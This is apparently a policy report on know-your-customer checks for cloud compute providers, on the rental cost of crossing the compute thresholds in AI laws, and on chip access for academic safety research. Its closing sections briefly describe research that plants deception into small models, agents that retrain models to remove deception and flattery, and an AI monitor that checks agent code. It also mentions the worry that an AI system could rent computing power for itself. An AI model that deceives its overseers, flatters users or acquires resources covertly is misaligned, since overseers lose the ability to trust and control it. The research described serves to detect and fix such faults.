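*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapts the banks' rules to companies that rent out computing power. Once a customer's total use approached a threshold, the provider would have to do four things.

1. Identify the customer, including its directors, its tax number and its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or owns at least 25% of it. The provider would check these details against government registers.
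2. Ask what the customer wants the computing power for and, where relevant, who is subletting it.
3. Monitor the customer's use for changes, such as a customer who said it would run a model but seems to be training one.
4. Report customers who match a high-risk profile set by the government, such as companies under export restrictions, and keep records of whom it served and whom it refused.

Egan and Heim suggested starting with a threshold equal to the number of operations it took to train a leading model of 2023, such as GPT-4. A provider can work out a customer's total from the customer's bills. For example, a customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days is billed for 720,000 GPU-hours. At the chips' full rated speed, that is 2.6 × 10^24 operations, about an eighth of what a GPT-4-sized run needs, so the customer can't have completed such a run on those chips.

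They preferred this to tighter limits on chip sales because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, while a government can't recall an exported chip. They opposed a complete ban on Chinese cloud customers because they thought those customers would turn to suppliers beyond American oversight. They also wanted providers to confirm that each customer is a real legal entity, in case an AI system tried to rent computing power for itself.

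### What providers can see without reading customers' data

To find out what cloud providers already know about their customers, Heim, Fist and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers for *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They also read the privacy policies of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and three smaller companies, CoreWeave, Lambda and FluidStack. Providers collect names, payment details and the internet addresses from which customers log in. Because they charge by the hour, they also know which chips each customer rented and for how long. A customer can give a false name but would find it very hard to alter the provider's own records of chips and hours.

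Providers also track power use and traffic between servers to keep their equipment working, and some record how busy each chip is. A large pretraining job keeps thousands of chips steadily busy, and they exchange a lot of data with each other but little with the outside. A provider could often recognise that pattern without opening the customer's files. It can't normally see a customer's code or training data, so it can't tell which model the customer is running or whether the data concerns viruses.

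Software has sorted AI jobs by model type with 95% accuracy in research tests, but Heim and colleagues warn that real data centres are more varied and that even a 5% error rate may be too high. If a provider ran 10,000 jobs a month, 10 of them large training runs, software that misjudged 5% of jobs would correctly flag 9 or 10 of the training runs but wrongly flag about 500 other jobs. If the provider first set aside every job on fewer than 1,000 chips, leaving 50 jobs including the 10 training runs, the software would wrongly flag only about 2. Such checks therefore work best on very large jobs.

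### Which duties bind in December 2026

The United States has drafted but not adopted a general know-your-customer (KYC) duty for cloud companies. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities. President Biden's order of October 2023 added foreign resellers and reports on AI training, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024). Under the proposal Commerce published in January 2024, American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would run customer identification programmes, and the department could restrict foreign hackers' access to American clouds. Cloud companies would also have to report any transaction with a foreign customer that they knew could result in a large AI model useful for cyberattacks, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically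 Expand Compliance Requirements*.

Egan and Heim had wanted to check only the largest customers, whatever their nationality, whereas the Commerce Department's proposal covered foreign customers of any size. It included free trials, according to Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024). Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* lists audits, government approval of each identification programme, and civil and criminal penalties among the proposal's burdens.

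AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. The entry relies on a copy of the text from March 2025, but there is no sign that Commerce has finished the rule since. Trump revoked the Biden order that was the basis for the training reports. The identity checks are based on an order Trump issued himself, so his administration could revive that part.

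The Remote Access Security Act, the bill that BIS supported, isn't law either. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reported that it was still moving through Congress at the end of July. If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

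The duties that bind American companies come from sanctions law and export controls. An American cloud company may not serve anyone on the Treasury's list of blocked people and companies, whatever the size of the order. Under the November 2026 rule, export controls now also require ownership checks when data centres outside the United States serve companies from China and other listed countries.

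Malaysia is writing its own rules. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that data centres will have to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import, but only for GPUs under American export controls. The government expects to put a data-centre bill to parliament in 2027. The trade ministry admitted in November that it did not yet have details of the operators' Chinese customers.

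India already has something closer to Egan and Heim's design. Under directions its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued in April 2022, data centres and cloud companies must record customers' validated names and addresses, their ownership and their reasons for hiring the service, and keep the records for at least five years. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that develop, sell or use AI systems, so renting out chips does not by itself trigger them.

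| Measure | Whom the provider must check | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American cloud proposal of January 2024 | Foreign customers of any size | Not adopted |
| Remote Access Security Act | Would let BIS write rules on remote access | Passed by the House only |
| American sanctions | Anyone who might be on the Treasury's list | In force |
| BIS rule of November 2026 | Customers with owners in listed countries, at data centres outside the United States | In force; some existing arrangements have until February 2027 |
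| Indian directions of 2022 | All customers of data centres and clouds | In force |
| Malaysian disclosure rules | Operators report controlled GPUs; customer details still being worked out | Planned |

### The companies between owner and user

A KYC duty works only if it falls on the company that deals with the user. A hyperscaler usually owns its chips, runs them and bills the user, so one company holds all the records. A neocloud may do the same, though it often rents its building. A reseller buys capacity in bulk and sells it under its own name, so the owner of the chips may know only the reseller. A tenant with a long contract can sublet capacity it doesn't need, as some AI companies were trying to do in November 2026, and then the tenant deals with the user.

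*Marketplaces* match renters with other people's machines. The marketplace holds the renter's account and payment details, and the machine's owner may see only that someone's job is running. On a *token-based network*, software matches users with machines and users pay in a cryptocurrency. The payment identifies a digital wallet, which may have no name attached. Often a company still runs the website or software that most users go through, and a law could put duties on that company.

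*Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data centre belonging to the Malaysian group YTL. If the report is right, YTL would have found Speedmatrix by checking its own customer, but would have had to ask further to find Alibaba. An analyst at MBSB Research told The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, that landlords who supply only space and power may have little idea who ultimately uses the chips, and that confidentiality agreements bind most operators.

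The November 2026 rule is meant to reach beyond the direct customer. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) advises companies to ask both who signed the contract and who ultimately benefits from the computing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to that information. A data centre may therefore be required to know who its customers' customers are without having a contractual right to find out.

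| Layer | Who deals with the user | What that company usually knows | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler | The owner of the chips | Account, payment, chips and hours; much more about large customers | The largest fleets |
| Neocloud | Usually the owner of the chips | The same, with fewer staff to check it | From a few dozen chips to hundreds of thousands |
| Reseller | The reseller | Account and payment; the owner may see only total use | As much as it can buy from others |
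| Subletting tenant | The tenant | Whatever its contract with the subtenant requires | Part of a larger contract, sometimes thousands of chips |
| Marketplace | The marketplace | Account and payment; the machine's owner may know neither | Many separate servers |
| Token-based network | Sometimes nobody | A wallet address, and whatever a website operator records | Small: the main public training run averaged about 136 chips |

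The last figure comes from Covenant-72B, whose average round involved 17 participants with at least eight B200s each. Reliable totals for marketplaces are harder to find because an owner can list one server on several of them, and adding up the advertised totals counts those chips more than once.

KYC also fits training networks like Covenant's poorly because contributors supply the chips and nobody rents them. That makes the organiser, who decides what to train, the person whose identity matters most. But networks can have gatekeepers, and a regulator could have asked Pluralis for its records of who joined its run.

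### Why a glut would strain the checks

During a shortage, a cloud provider loses almost nothing by refusing a doubtful customer, because the next customer in the queue takes the chips. But if the chips would otherwise stand idle, a neocloud that turns away someone who wants 500 H100s for a month (365,000 GPU-hours) loses $219,000, assuming rent of $1.00 per GPU-hour and running costs of $0.40.

Lower prices also make it harder for providers to recover the cost of checking customers. If it costs $500 to verify a company's owners, a provider charging $2.50 an hour recovers that from the profit on about 240 GPU-hours. At $1.00 it takes about 830 GPU-hours, and at $0.50 it takes 5,000. Providers would be most tempted to skip checks on their smallest customers, though the profit on a large one would still cover a thorough investigation.

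A glut might also reduce the number of cloud companies to supervise, since many neoclouds would close or sell to larger ones. But tenants with long contracts would have more unwanted capacity to sublet, and sellers of scattered servers would have more reason to use marketplaces. Officials could therefore face fewer owners of large clusters but more intermediaries, who would be new to checking customers.

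Egan and Heim expected the scheme to be a light burden because they thought it would affect only a few customers of a few rich providers, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. By 2026 indebted neoclouds also owned large clusters, and a bust would leave some of those clusters with lenders who have never run a cloud. The history of banking regulation also shows that legal duties achieve little without penalties. Egan and Heim write that American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and that few banks complied until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000.

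### Training at scale and running one server

Weak customer checks at small venues would matter little for the training of leading models. An eight-chip H100 server running at 40% of its rated speed would take about 200 years to perform as many operations as GPT-4's training did. Scattered servers can't make up the difference together because the links between them are too slow, so a near-frontier developer still needs a large connected cluster. The few companies that can supply one have the resources to check who their customers are.

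The same server can, however, run inference on an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. The server has about 1% of the computing power at which BIS's November rule applies, so neither that rule nor Egan and Heim's threshold would flag its renter. Egan and Heim noted that smaller models can already raise chemical and biological risks, but they accepted this gap because they thought a threshold low enough to catch every model would burden industry and collect too much information to be useful.

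A lower threshold would still miss most people who use open-weight models, because they buy answers from a host instead of renting chips. The American proposal of 2024 covered services on which customers can run software they choose, so it would probably exclude a host that sells only a model's answers. Heim and colleagues also exclude such services from their definition of a compute provider. A cloud company could identify the host, but only the host could identify its thousands of users.

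If police trace an attack to a rented server, the provider's ordinary payment and login records may still lead them to the renter, or at least to the next intermediary. Heim and colleagues compare these records with those that telephone companies keep for investigators. Tracing would work less well where the only record is a wallet address.

### Remedies and what they would cost

The cheapest way to cover large training jobs is to require customer checks only above a capacity threshold. Suppose a law required checks on anyone renting at least 500 H100s, or the equivalent, at one time. A neocloud with 20,000 H100s could have at most 40 such customers at once. If a full investigation of each cost $10,000, the total would be $400,000 a year, or about 0.2% of the neocloud's revenue at $1.00 per GPU-hour with every chip rented. Checking 20,000 small customers at $50 each would cost $1 million,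 and some of them would leave for a provider that didn't check.

Governments can set such a threshold by the number of chips in use or by total operations. A chip threshold is easier to apply because the number appears in the order. A limit on total operations also catches customers who use fewer chips for longer, but the provider has to keep a running total for each customer. Customers may also divide work among providers, as bank customers once divided large deposits to avoid reports. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to share information, and Heim and colleagues want every provider to report in the same form.

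A shared register of large customers would do this, but American competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other. Egan and Heim ask the government to publish guidance on what the law allows. The register would also be commercially sensitive, since a sudden increase in a company's chip use could reveal that it was training a new model. The MBSB analyst suggests confidential reports to the authorities in Malaysia, which would at least keep the information from competitors.

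Governments can also put the duty on hardware sellers, as the November 2026 rule does by expecting exporters to keep records of a foreign data centre's checks. This works well when data centres badly need new chips. In a glut they could refuse to answer and use the chips they have, and a failed company might have no plans to buy more. BIS has other means of pressure. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that after the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies on 24 November, Malaysia arranged to notify data-centre operators not to host or serve them. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) adds that Washington could restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

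Customer checks affect competition between cloud companies, though Heim and colleagues expected the effect to be small because they had in mind customers who spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The November rule applies at 758 H100s, which rent for about $17 million a year at $2.50 per chip-hour and $7 million at $1.00. The Business Times' *'Chilling effect'* cites analysts at DBS, a Singaporean bank, who expect the new licensing requirements to hurt non-American cloud companies most. Analysts at the brokerage CGS International expect American hyperscalers to benefit. The rule also adds licence requirements for shipments to five countries, so the customer checks account for only part of these expected effects.

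Privacy is the main argument for exempting small users. A student who rents one GPU for an afternoon, or a journalist analysing leaked documents, poses little risk and may have good reasons not to hand over a passport. Small marketplaces would also have to store copies of those passports securely. Heim and colleagues suggest occasional spot checks for less risky activities, continuous monitoring for riskier ones, and waiving AI safety rules for smaller customers. Providers could keep ordinary billing records for everyone and release detailed ones only when an investigation or court case requires it.

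Heim and colleagues note that some measurements of chip activity might expose details of a customer's data, which is a risk for large customers too. Foreign governments may also hesitate to use American clouds if the clouds report to Washington. *Confidential computing* uses protected hardware to prove a fact about a job without revealing the rest. It might eventually ease both problems, but it needs more development before providers could rely on it for customer checks.

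Rental contracts could help identify users whom a direct customer check misses. An owner could require resellers and tenants to identify anyone who uses more than a set number of its chips, to impose the same requirements on their own customers, and to give up the capacity if they refuse. Existing tenants have little reason to accept this before their contracts expire. A lender that takes over a neocloud could write these terms into each new contract, though every tenant it lost would delay repayment of the loan.

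## What it would cost to reach the compute thresholds written into law

Several AI laws impose duties on a developer once training its model takes more than a set number of operations. Cheap chips would let smaller developers cross these compute thresholds. Reaching the European Union's main threshold, 10^25 FLOP, costs about $17.6 million in rent at $2.50 per GPU-hour and about $7 million at $1.00.

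### What the thresholds trigger

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This test is only indicative, and a model that took 10^24 FLOP but can only transcribe speech doesn't count. The guidelines aren't binding on developers.

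The 10^25 threshold is in the Act itself. Above it, the Commission presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones and therefore poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for harm that could spread widely through the EU. The EU kept this figure when it amended the Act in July 2026, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The duties on general-purpose models continued without delay, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

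Three American states set their compute threshold at 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 dates from September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. New York rewrote its RAISE Act in early 2026 to match SB 53 more closely. Illinois passed a law modelled on SB 53 that July, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. All three states reserve the heaviest duties for developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

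| Training operations | Law | Main duties | Changes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | EU AI Act, as the guidelines interpret it | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data | Fines possible from August |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | The same, plus notifying the Commission, assessing and reducing risks, reporting incidents and protecting the model from attackers | Fines possible from August; threshold unchanged |
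| 10^26 | California SB 53 | A basic public report on each model and reports of safety incidents; above $500 million in revenue, also a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | None to the threshold; first official review due by 1 January 2027 |
| 10^26 | New York RAISE Act | Much as in California; above $500 million, also a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs | Revenue test replaced tests of spending on computing |
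| 10^26 | Illinois SB 315 | Much as in California; above $500 million, also yearly independent audits from 2028 | New law; most of it starts on 1 January 2027 |

Fine-tuning someone else's model rarely triggers these legal duties. Under the EU guidelines, a company takes on a developer's duties if its changes use more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. The fine-tuning of Covenant-72B described earlier used little more than 1% of the original's computing. California's definition covers only developers who use more than 10^26 operations themselves. New York exempts companies that merely host or build on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so a neocloud that serves an open-weight model has no duties under that law.

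### What each threshold costs in rent

The costs in the table below are calculated with the rental-cost formula given earlier, assuming H100s running at 40% of their rated speed. The row for 3.3 × 10^24 shows the threshold at which the EU duties apply to someone who modifies a systemic-risk model and can neither find out nor estimate how much computing the original took.

| Operations | H100-hours | Rent at $2.50 | At $1.00 | At $0.40 | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
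|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 70,000 | $176,000 | $70,000 | $28,000 | 33 |
| 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.3 million | $5.9 million | $2.3 million | $0.9 million | 1,100 |
| 10^25 | 7 million | $17.6 million | $7 million | $2.8 million | 3,300 |
| 10^26 | 70 million | $176 million | $70 million | $28 million | 33,000 |

These sums leave out staff and experiments. The EU doesn't count failed experiments towards the threshold either, but it does count the computing a developer uses to generate private training data, including data it throws away.

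Regulators count the operations that chips perform. A developer that organises its chips badly gets fewer operations per hour, so it pays more to reach a threshold. An H100 performs 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts both equally. A developer that can train in 8-bit numbers therefore reaches 10^25 operations for about half the rent.

| H100s used to reach 10^25 | H100-hours | Rent at $2.50 | At $1.00 | At $0.40 |
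|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of rated speed, 16-bit | 14 million | $35 million | $14 million | $5.6 million |
| 40%, 16-bit | 7 million | $17.6 million | $7 million | $2.8 million |
| 50%, 16-bit | 5.6 million | $14 million | $5.6 million | $2.2 million |
| 40%, 8-bit | 3.5 million | $8.8 million | $3.5 million | $1.4 million |

The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, so a developer who honestly reports 8 × 10^24 might already have crossed the threshold.

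For a training run of 10^26 operations, finding enough connected chips is a bigger obstacle than paying the rent. The run needs about 33,000 H100s working together for 90 days, drawing some 55 megawatts with cooling. Musk said 5,000-chip blocks were getting cheaper in late 2026, but this run needs more than six times as many chips. Even with newer B200s, it would take about 14,000. A developer could use 8,000 H100s for a year instead, but competitors would have moved ahead by the time the model was ready. Few owners have clusters large enough for the 90-day run, and those who do can usually find bigger customers.

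The 10^25 threshold is much easier to reach, since 3,300 H100s fit within the blocks Musk described. That number is still more than four times the 758 H100s that a foreign data centre may rent to Chinese-owned customers without an American licence. A bankrupt neocloud's 1,000 chips would take almost ten months to reach the threshold.

An eight-chip server could perform 10^23 operations in a year, and training Covenant-72B took about five times as many. When a group trains a model together, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the developer. The organiser of an internet training run could therefore have duties under EU law if the group offers the model on the European market as part of a commercial activity.

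### Why lawmakers chose to count operations

Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much computing it will use, because it has to reserve the chips, but nobody can measure the model's abilities until there is a model to test. The EU relies on this by requiring developers to estimate their total before the main run, and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25 floating-point operations.

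Counting operations also combines the size of the model and the amount of training data in one number. The Commission admits that this number is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) similarly argues that lawmakers use training compute mainly because it is an easy way to pick out potentially dangerous models in advance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes training compute as an initial filter, with closer examination to follow.

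The cost of compute kept small developers below the thresholds, so nobody had to define "small". California's legislators wrote that they wanted to track the most advanced AI while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The Commission's draft guidelines had set the lower threshold at 10^22 FLOP, as Freshfields points out, but in 2025 the Commission raised it to 10^23 because the models below that level on its list of examples came from non-commercial groups, such as universities. At $0.40 per GPU-hour, however, 10^23 FLOP costs $28,000, not much more than the $17,600 that 10^22 FLOP costs at $2.50. In a deep glut, many of the groups the Commission meant to spare could exceed the new threshold. The Act exempts models used only for research before they reach the market, but a university that offered its model commercially could lose that exemption.

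### Cheap runs by small companies

When a law measures computing in dollars, falling prices can take models out of its scope. Under the first version of New York's RAISE Act, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a frontier model was one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in computing. On H100s at 40% of rated speed, a run of that size costs less than $100 million once rents fall below about $1.42 an hour, so a glut that pushed rents below that level would have exempted the same model. The Act also covered models distilled from frontier models if their computing cost more than $5 million. That buys 2.8 × 10^24 operations at $2.50 an hour and 7 × 10^24 at $1.00, so developers could have used 2.5 times as much computing on a distilled model before the law applied.

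Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment replaced the spending test for large developers with the $500 million revenue test. Revenue doesn't depend on chip prices, but the test lets a developer with little revenue train a frontier model under lighter rules. Suppose a start-up with $100 million from investors and almost no sales rents 33,000 H100s at $1.00 an hour each and trains a model with just over 10^26 operations for $70 million. In California it must publish basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, report serious incidents within 15 days, and not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. Unlike a rival with $600 million in revenue and an identical model, it doesn't have to publish a safety framework or summarise any risk assessment.

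A start-up with $200 million could already do this at 2026 prices, so a glut would widen an existing gap. California's legislators foresaw part of the problem, writing that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state might then need another law.

A bust could also move developers above or below the revenue threshold. A developer whose sales fell from $600 million to $400 million would be free of the heavier duties the following year, though its models would be as capable as before. But the test also counts the revenue of affiliates, including any company that controls the developer, so a failing developer could face the heavier duties again if a large technology company or investment group took it over.

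The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, whatever its developer's revenue, so cheaper computing would bring developers with smaller budgets under the rule. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, $10 million pays for a run the size of Kimi K2.5's, which is under the threshold. At $1.00 it would buy nearly 1.5 × 10^25 operations, enough to cross it. If the model had a free and open-source licence, its developer would also lose the Act's exemption from some documentation duties. If risk assessment, outside testing and legal advice cost $1 million, they would add 6% to the rent for a 10^25 run at $2.50, 14% at $1.00 and 36% at $0.40.

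A small company can try to avoid these duties by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced. Because the largest training runs are far above 10^26, a company whose model is just over 10^25 would often have a good case. But it has to supply the evidence and carry out the duties while the Commission decides, and the Commission won't accept the company's safeguards as proof that the model poses no systemic risk.

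### Why better algorithms are the bigger problem

A fall in rents changes who can afford a given number of operations, while better algorithms reduce the number a model needs. A capable model can therefore end up below a threshold meant for models like it. This has probably happened already. By Epoch AI's speculative estimate, GPT-5's training stayed under the 10^26 threshold in the three state laws, although it was OpenAI's leading model when it came out. Kimi K2.5, which slightly outscored OpenAI's o3, is under the EU's threshold of 10^25. Distillation may explain part of this, because the Commission doesn't count the computing that trained the model whose answers a developer copies.

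If better methods cut the operations needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^25 in about two years. A fall in rents from $2.50 to $1.00 would lower the model's cost as much as about ten months of such progress, and a fall to $0.40 as much as about 20 months. Rents could recover after a glut, but developers would keep the better methods.

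After one year of such progress and a fall in rent to $1.00 per chip-hour, a model that had needed 10^26 operations and $176 million in rent would need 3.3 × 10^25 operations and $23 million. More developers could train it, and doing so would not give them duties under the three state laws, because the model would be below the threshold.

The thresholds also don't account for how much better a trained model performs when a user pays for more tokens, as in AISI's hacking tests. With cheap chips, a user could get better results from a model trained with far less compute than any threshold.

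### Changing the thresholds

The thresholds could change. The EU Act requires the Commission to amend them when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that the Commission could also add new thresholds. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which the Legislature would have to enact. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that a definition covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result.

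If a glut of chips brought many small companies over the 10^25 threshold, the obvious remedy would be to raise it, but if better algorithms were putting dangerous abilities within reach of smaller training runs, the obvious remedy would be to lower it. The Commission's stated aim of singling out the most advanced models favours raising it. That would be the wrong choice if the danger came from a fixed ability, such as breaking into a company network, that stayed just as dangerous after the best models had become more capable.

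Capability tests address that problem directly, and EU law already allows for them. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk based on factors such as its number of users and its access to tools. However, tests happen only after the developer has trained the model, and for open-weight models they would have to happen before release. A tester with a small token budget may also miss what an attacker could do with a large one, and a glut would make the larger budget cheaper for both. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that outside evaluation was still developing and that evaluators might use inconsistent methods.

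Rules can also apply to the developer instead of to each model. Revenue is easy to verify, but it is a poor guide to the danger of a model trained with investors' money. A better measure might be the total operations a developer uses for training and experiments in a year. That would include much of the work that the present thresholds leave out, and officials could use the provider's billing records to help check it. Because the measure counts operations rather than spending, a developer could not drop out of the rules just because rents fell. Lower rents would bring more developers under the rules, though, so the limit would have to be high enough to leave out most universities.

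The simplest fix for the state laws would be to require risk assessments regardless of revenue. A developer would have to assess the risks if it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or if its smaller model did well on a test of dangerous abilities. States could keep the $500 million revenue condition for duties that cost every company about the same, such as Illinois's yearly audits.

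Legislators would also need to reconsider fines. The EU's maximum fine of €15 million is more than twice the rent for a 10^25 run at $1.00, enough to bankrupt a small company. New York's amendment cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The new maximum is less than 2% of the rent for a 10^26 run at the same price.

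## Cheap computing power for academic and independent safety research

Tests of a model's dangerous abilities are more credible when someone other than its developer runs them. The researchers best placed to do so work at universities, charities and small independent laboratories. Cheap chips would help them, but less than their complaints about scarce computing suggest, because most of their experiments cost less than the salaries of the people who run them. Donors who made their fortunes in technology pay many of those salaries, so a bust that made chips cheaper could also leave safety researchers with less money to use them.

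### What the work costs in chips

Safety researchers study how AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. Some do interpretability research, in which they record the numbers that pass through a model's layers and look for patterns that explain its answers. Others test what a model can do and whether it misbehaves under pressure. Many train small models, sometimes planting a known fault, such as a habit of lying, to see whether a detection method finds it. In 2026 some also ran AI agents that planned and carried out experiments.

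Two studies report measured training times. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) timed the pretraining of small models, including Pythia, a family of open models built for studying how models change as they train. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents retrained small models to remove faults such as deception, and each attempt took about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200. The table prices every chip as an H100, although an H200 rents for somewhat more.

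| Work | GPU-hours | At $2.50 | At $1.00 | At $0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt to retrain a small model (Chen and colleagues) | 0.5 | $1.25 | $0.50 | $0.20 |
| About 150 attempts to remove one fault (Chen and colleagues) | 75 | $188 | $75 | $30 |
| Pretraining Pythia with 1 billion parameters (Khandelwal and colleagues) | 768 | $1,900 | $770 | $310 |
| Pretraining Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters (Khandelwal and colleagues) | 6,144 | $15,400 | $6,100 | $2,500 |
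| One eight-H100 server for 30 days | 5,760 | $14,400 | $5,800 | $2,300 |

The last row is a rough price for a month of interpretability work on a very large open-weight model. Researchers seldom publish measured figures. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that only 16.5% of papers on large general-purpose models stated how many GPUs the work used. For testing, the $46 attempt on AISI's simulated network is a rough guide to the price.

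Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 first authors, whose typical project had four contributors and lasted 123 days. The typical published paper used four GPUs. Running four H100s nonstop for 123 days would cost $29,500 at $2.50 per GPU-hour and $11,800 at $1.00. Four people working half-time over the same period would cost $67,000, at a full-time rate of $100,000 a year each.

### How scarce chips are for academics

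Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, examined 650 notable models and picked out the quarter that used the most computing for their time. Academic laboratories built about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. In 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference, teams with industry authors reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams did. The researchers worry that academics will scrutinise influential models less as a result, and they want public computing programmes to give priority to interpretability, safety and security.

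In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed academics about their access to computing power. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's computing at three out of five or lower, and some waited two or three days for a turn. Only 50 people replied, recruited through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, so the percentages are rough. The most relevant finding for a glut is that 85% had no budget for cloud computing, so cheaper rental would not help them.

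Hao and colleagues found little change between 2022 and 2024. Each year, about half or more of the projects used one to four GPUs, most often A100s, and the most common model was Meta's open-weight Llama. Researchers choose projects that fit the chips they have, so this doesn't prove that four GPUs were enough. But in an older survey of more than 400 AI researchers by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, more respondents named talent than computing power as the limit on their projects. None of these surveys reports separate results for safety researchers.

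By 2026 even Nvidia's researchers were short of GPUs. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads one of its research groups, told Fortune (2026) that his team's main complaint was that it wanted more. American academics can apply for free time on shared machines. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a government programme, supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. An older programme, ACCESS, has served more than 2,000 institutions. But from 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up 71% of the users of these national resources. The current ACCESS award ends in 2027. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent NAIRR.

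### What cheap old chips would and would not open up

Controlled pretraining experiments would benefit most. To find out whether a certain kind of training data causes a fault, a researcher has to train the same model several times, changing one thing each time. Khandelwal and colleagues write that academic groups often skip such experiments because of the cost. Ten versions of the larger Pythia model would cost $154,000 at $2.50 per GPU-hour, $61,000 at $1.00 and $25,000 at $0.40. One eight-H100 server would take 320 days to train all ten, but ten servers could finish in 32 days, since the runs don't depend on one another.

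Old chips would also let researchers study large open-weight models for longer, though these trail the best closed models by some months. The chips would not give anyone a closed model's parameters. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve the training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. About 60 hours of this work produced a model that scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Only people Anthropic trusted with the unfinished model could run that experiment, whatever chips cost.

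| Research | What it needs | Effect of cheap H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Planting or removing faults in small models | One chip for minutes or hours | Little: already cheap |
| Looking inside large open-weight models | A server for weeks | Moderate |
| Comparing many small pretraining runs | Several servers for a month or more | Large |
| Testing closed models | The company's permission and its price per token | Almost none unless the company cuts its price |
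| Changing how a closed model is trained | The model's parameters | None |
| Finding faults that appear only in the largest new models | Thousands of connected chips | Small: even a near-frontier run would cost millions |

Safety research that only company staff can do depends on how the company divides its chips. The reference case in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) assigns 50% to developing stronger models, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. These shares are assumptions in a theoretical model, but they illustrate how the three uses compete. In a glut, a company that had kept its safety team could give it any idle chips without turning customers away.

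### When AI agents do the experiments

Chen and colleagues studied ten faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to requests designed to get around a model's safeguards. For each fault, they ran five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposed a training method and wrote a description of it. A separate AI monitor checked the code before the agent trained the model. Another program then scored the result on test questions the agents never saw, and the agent started again with a new idea.

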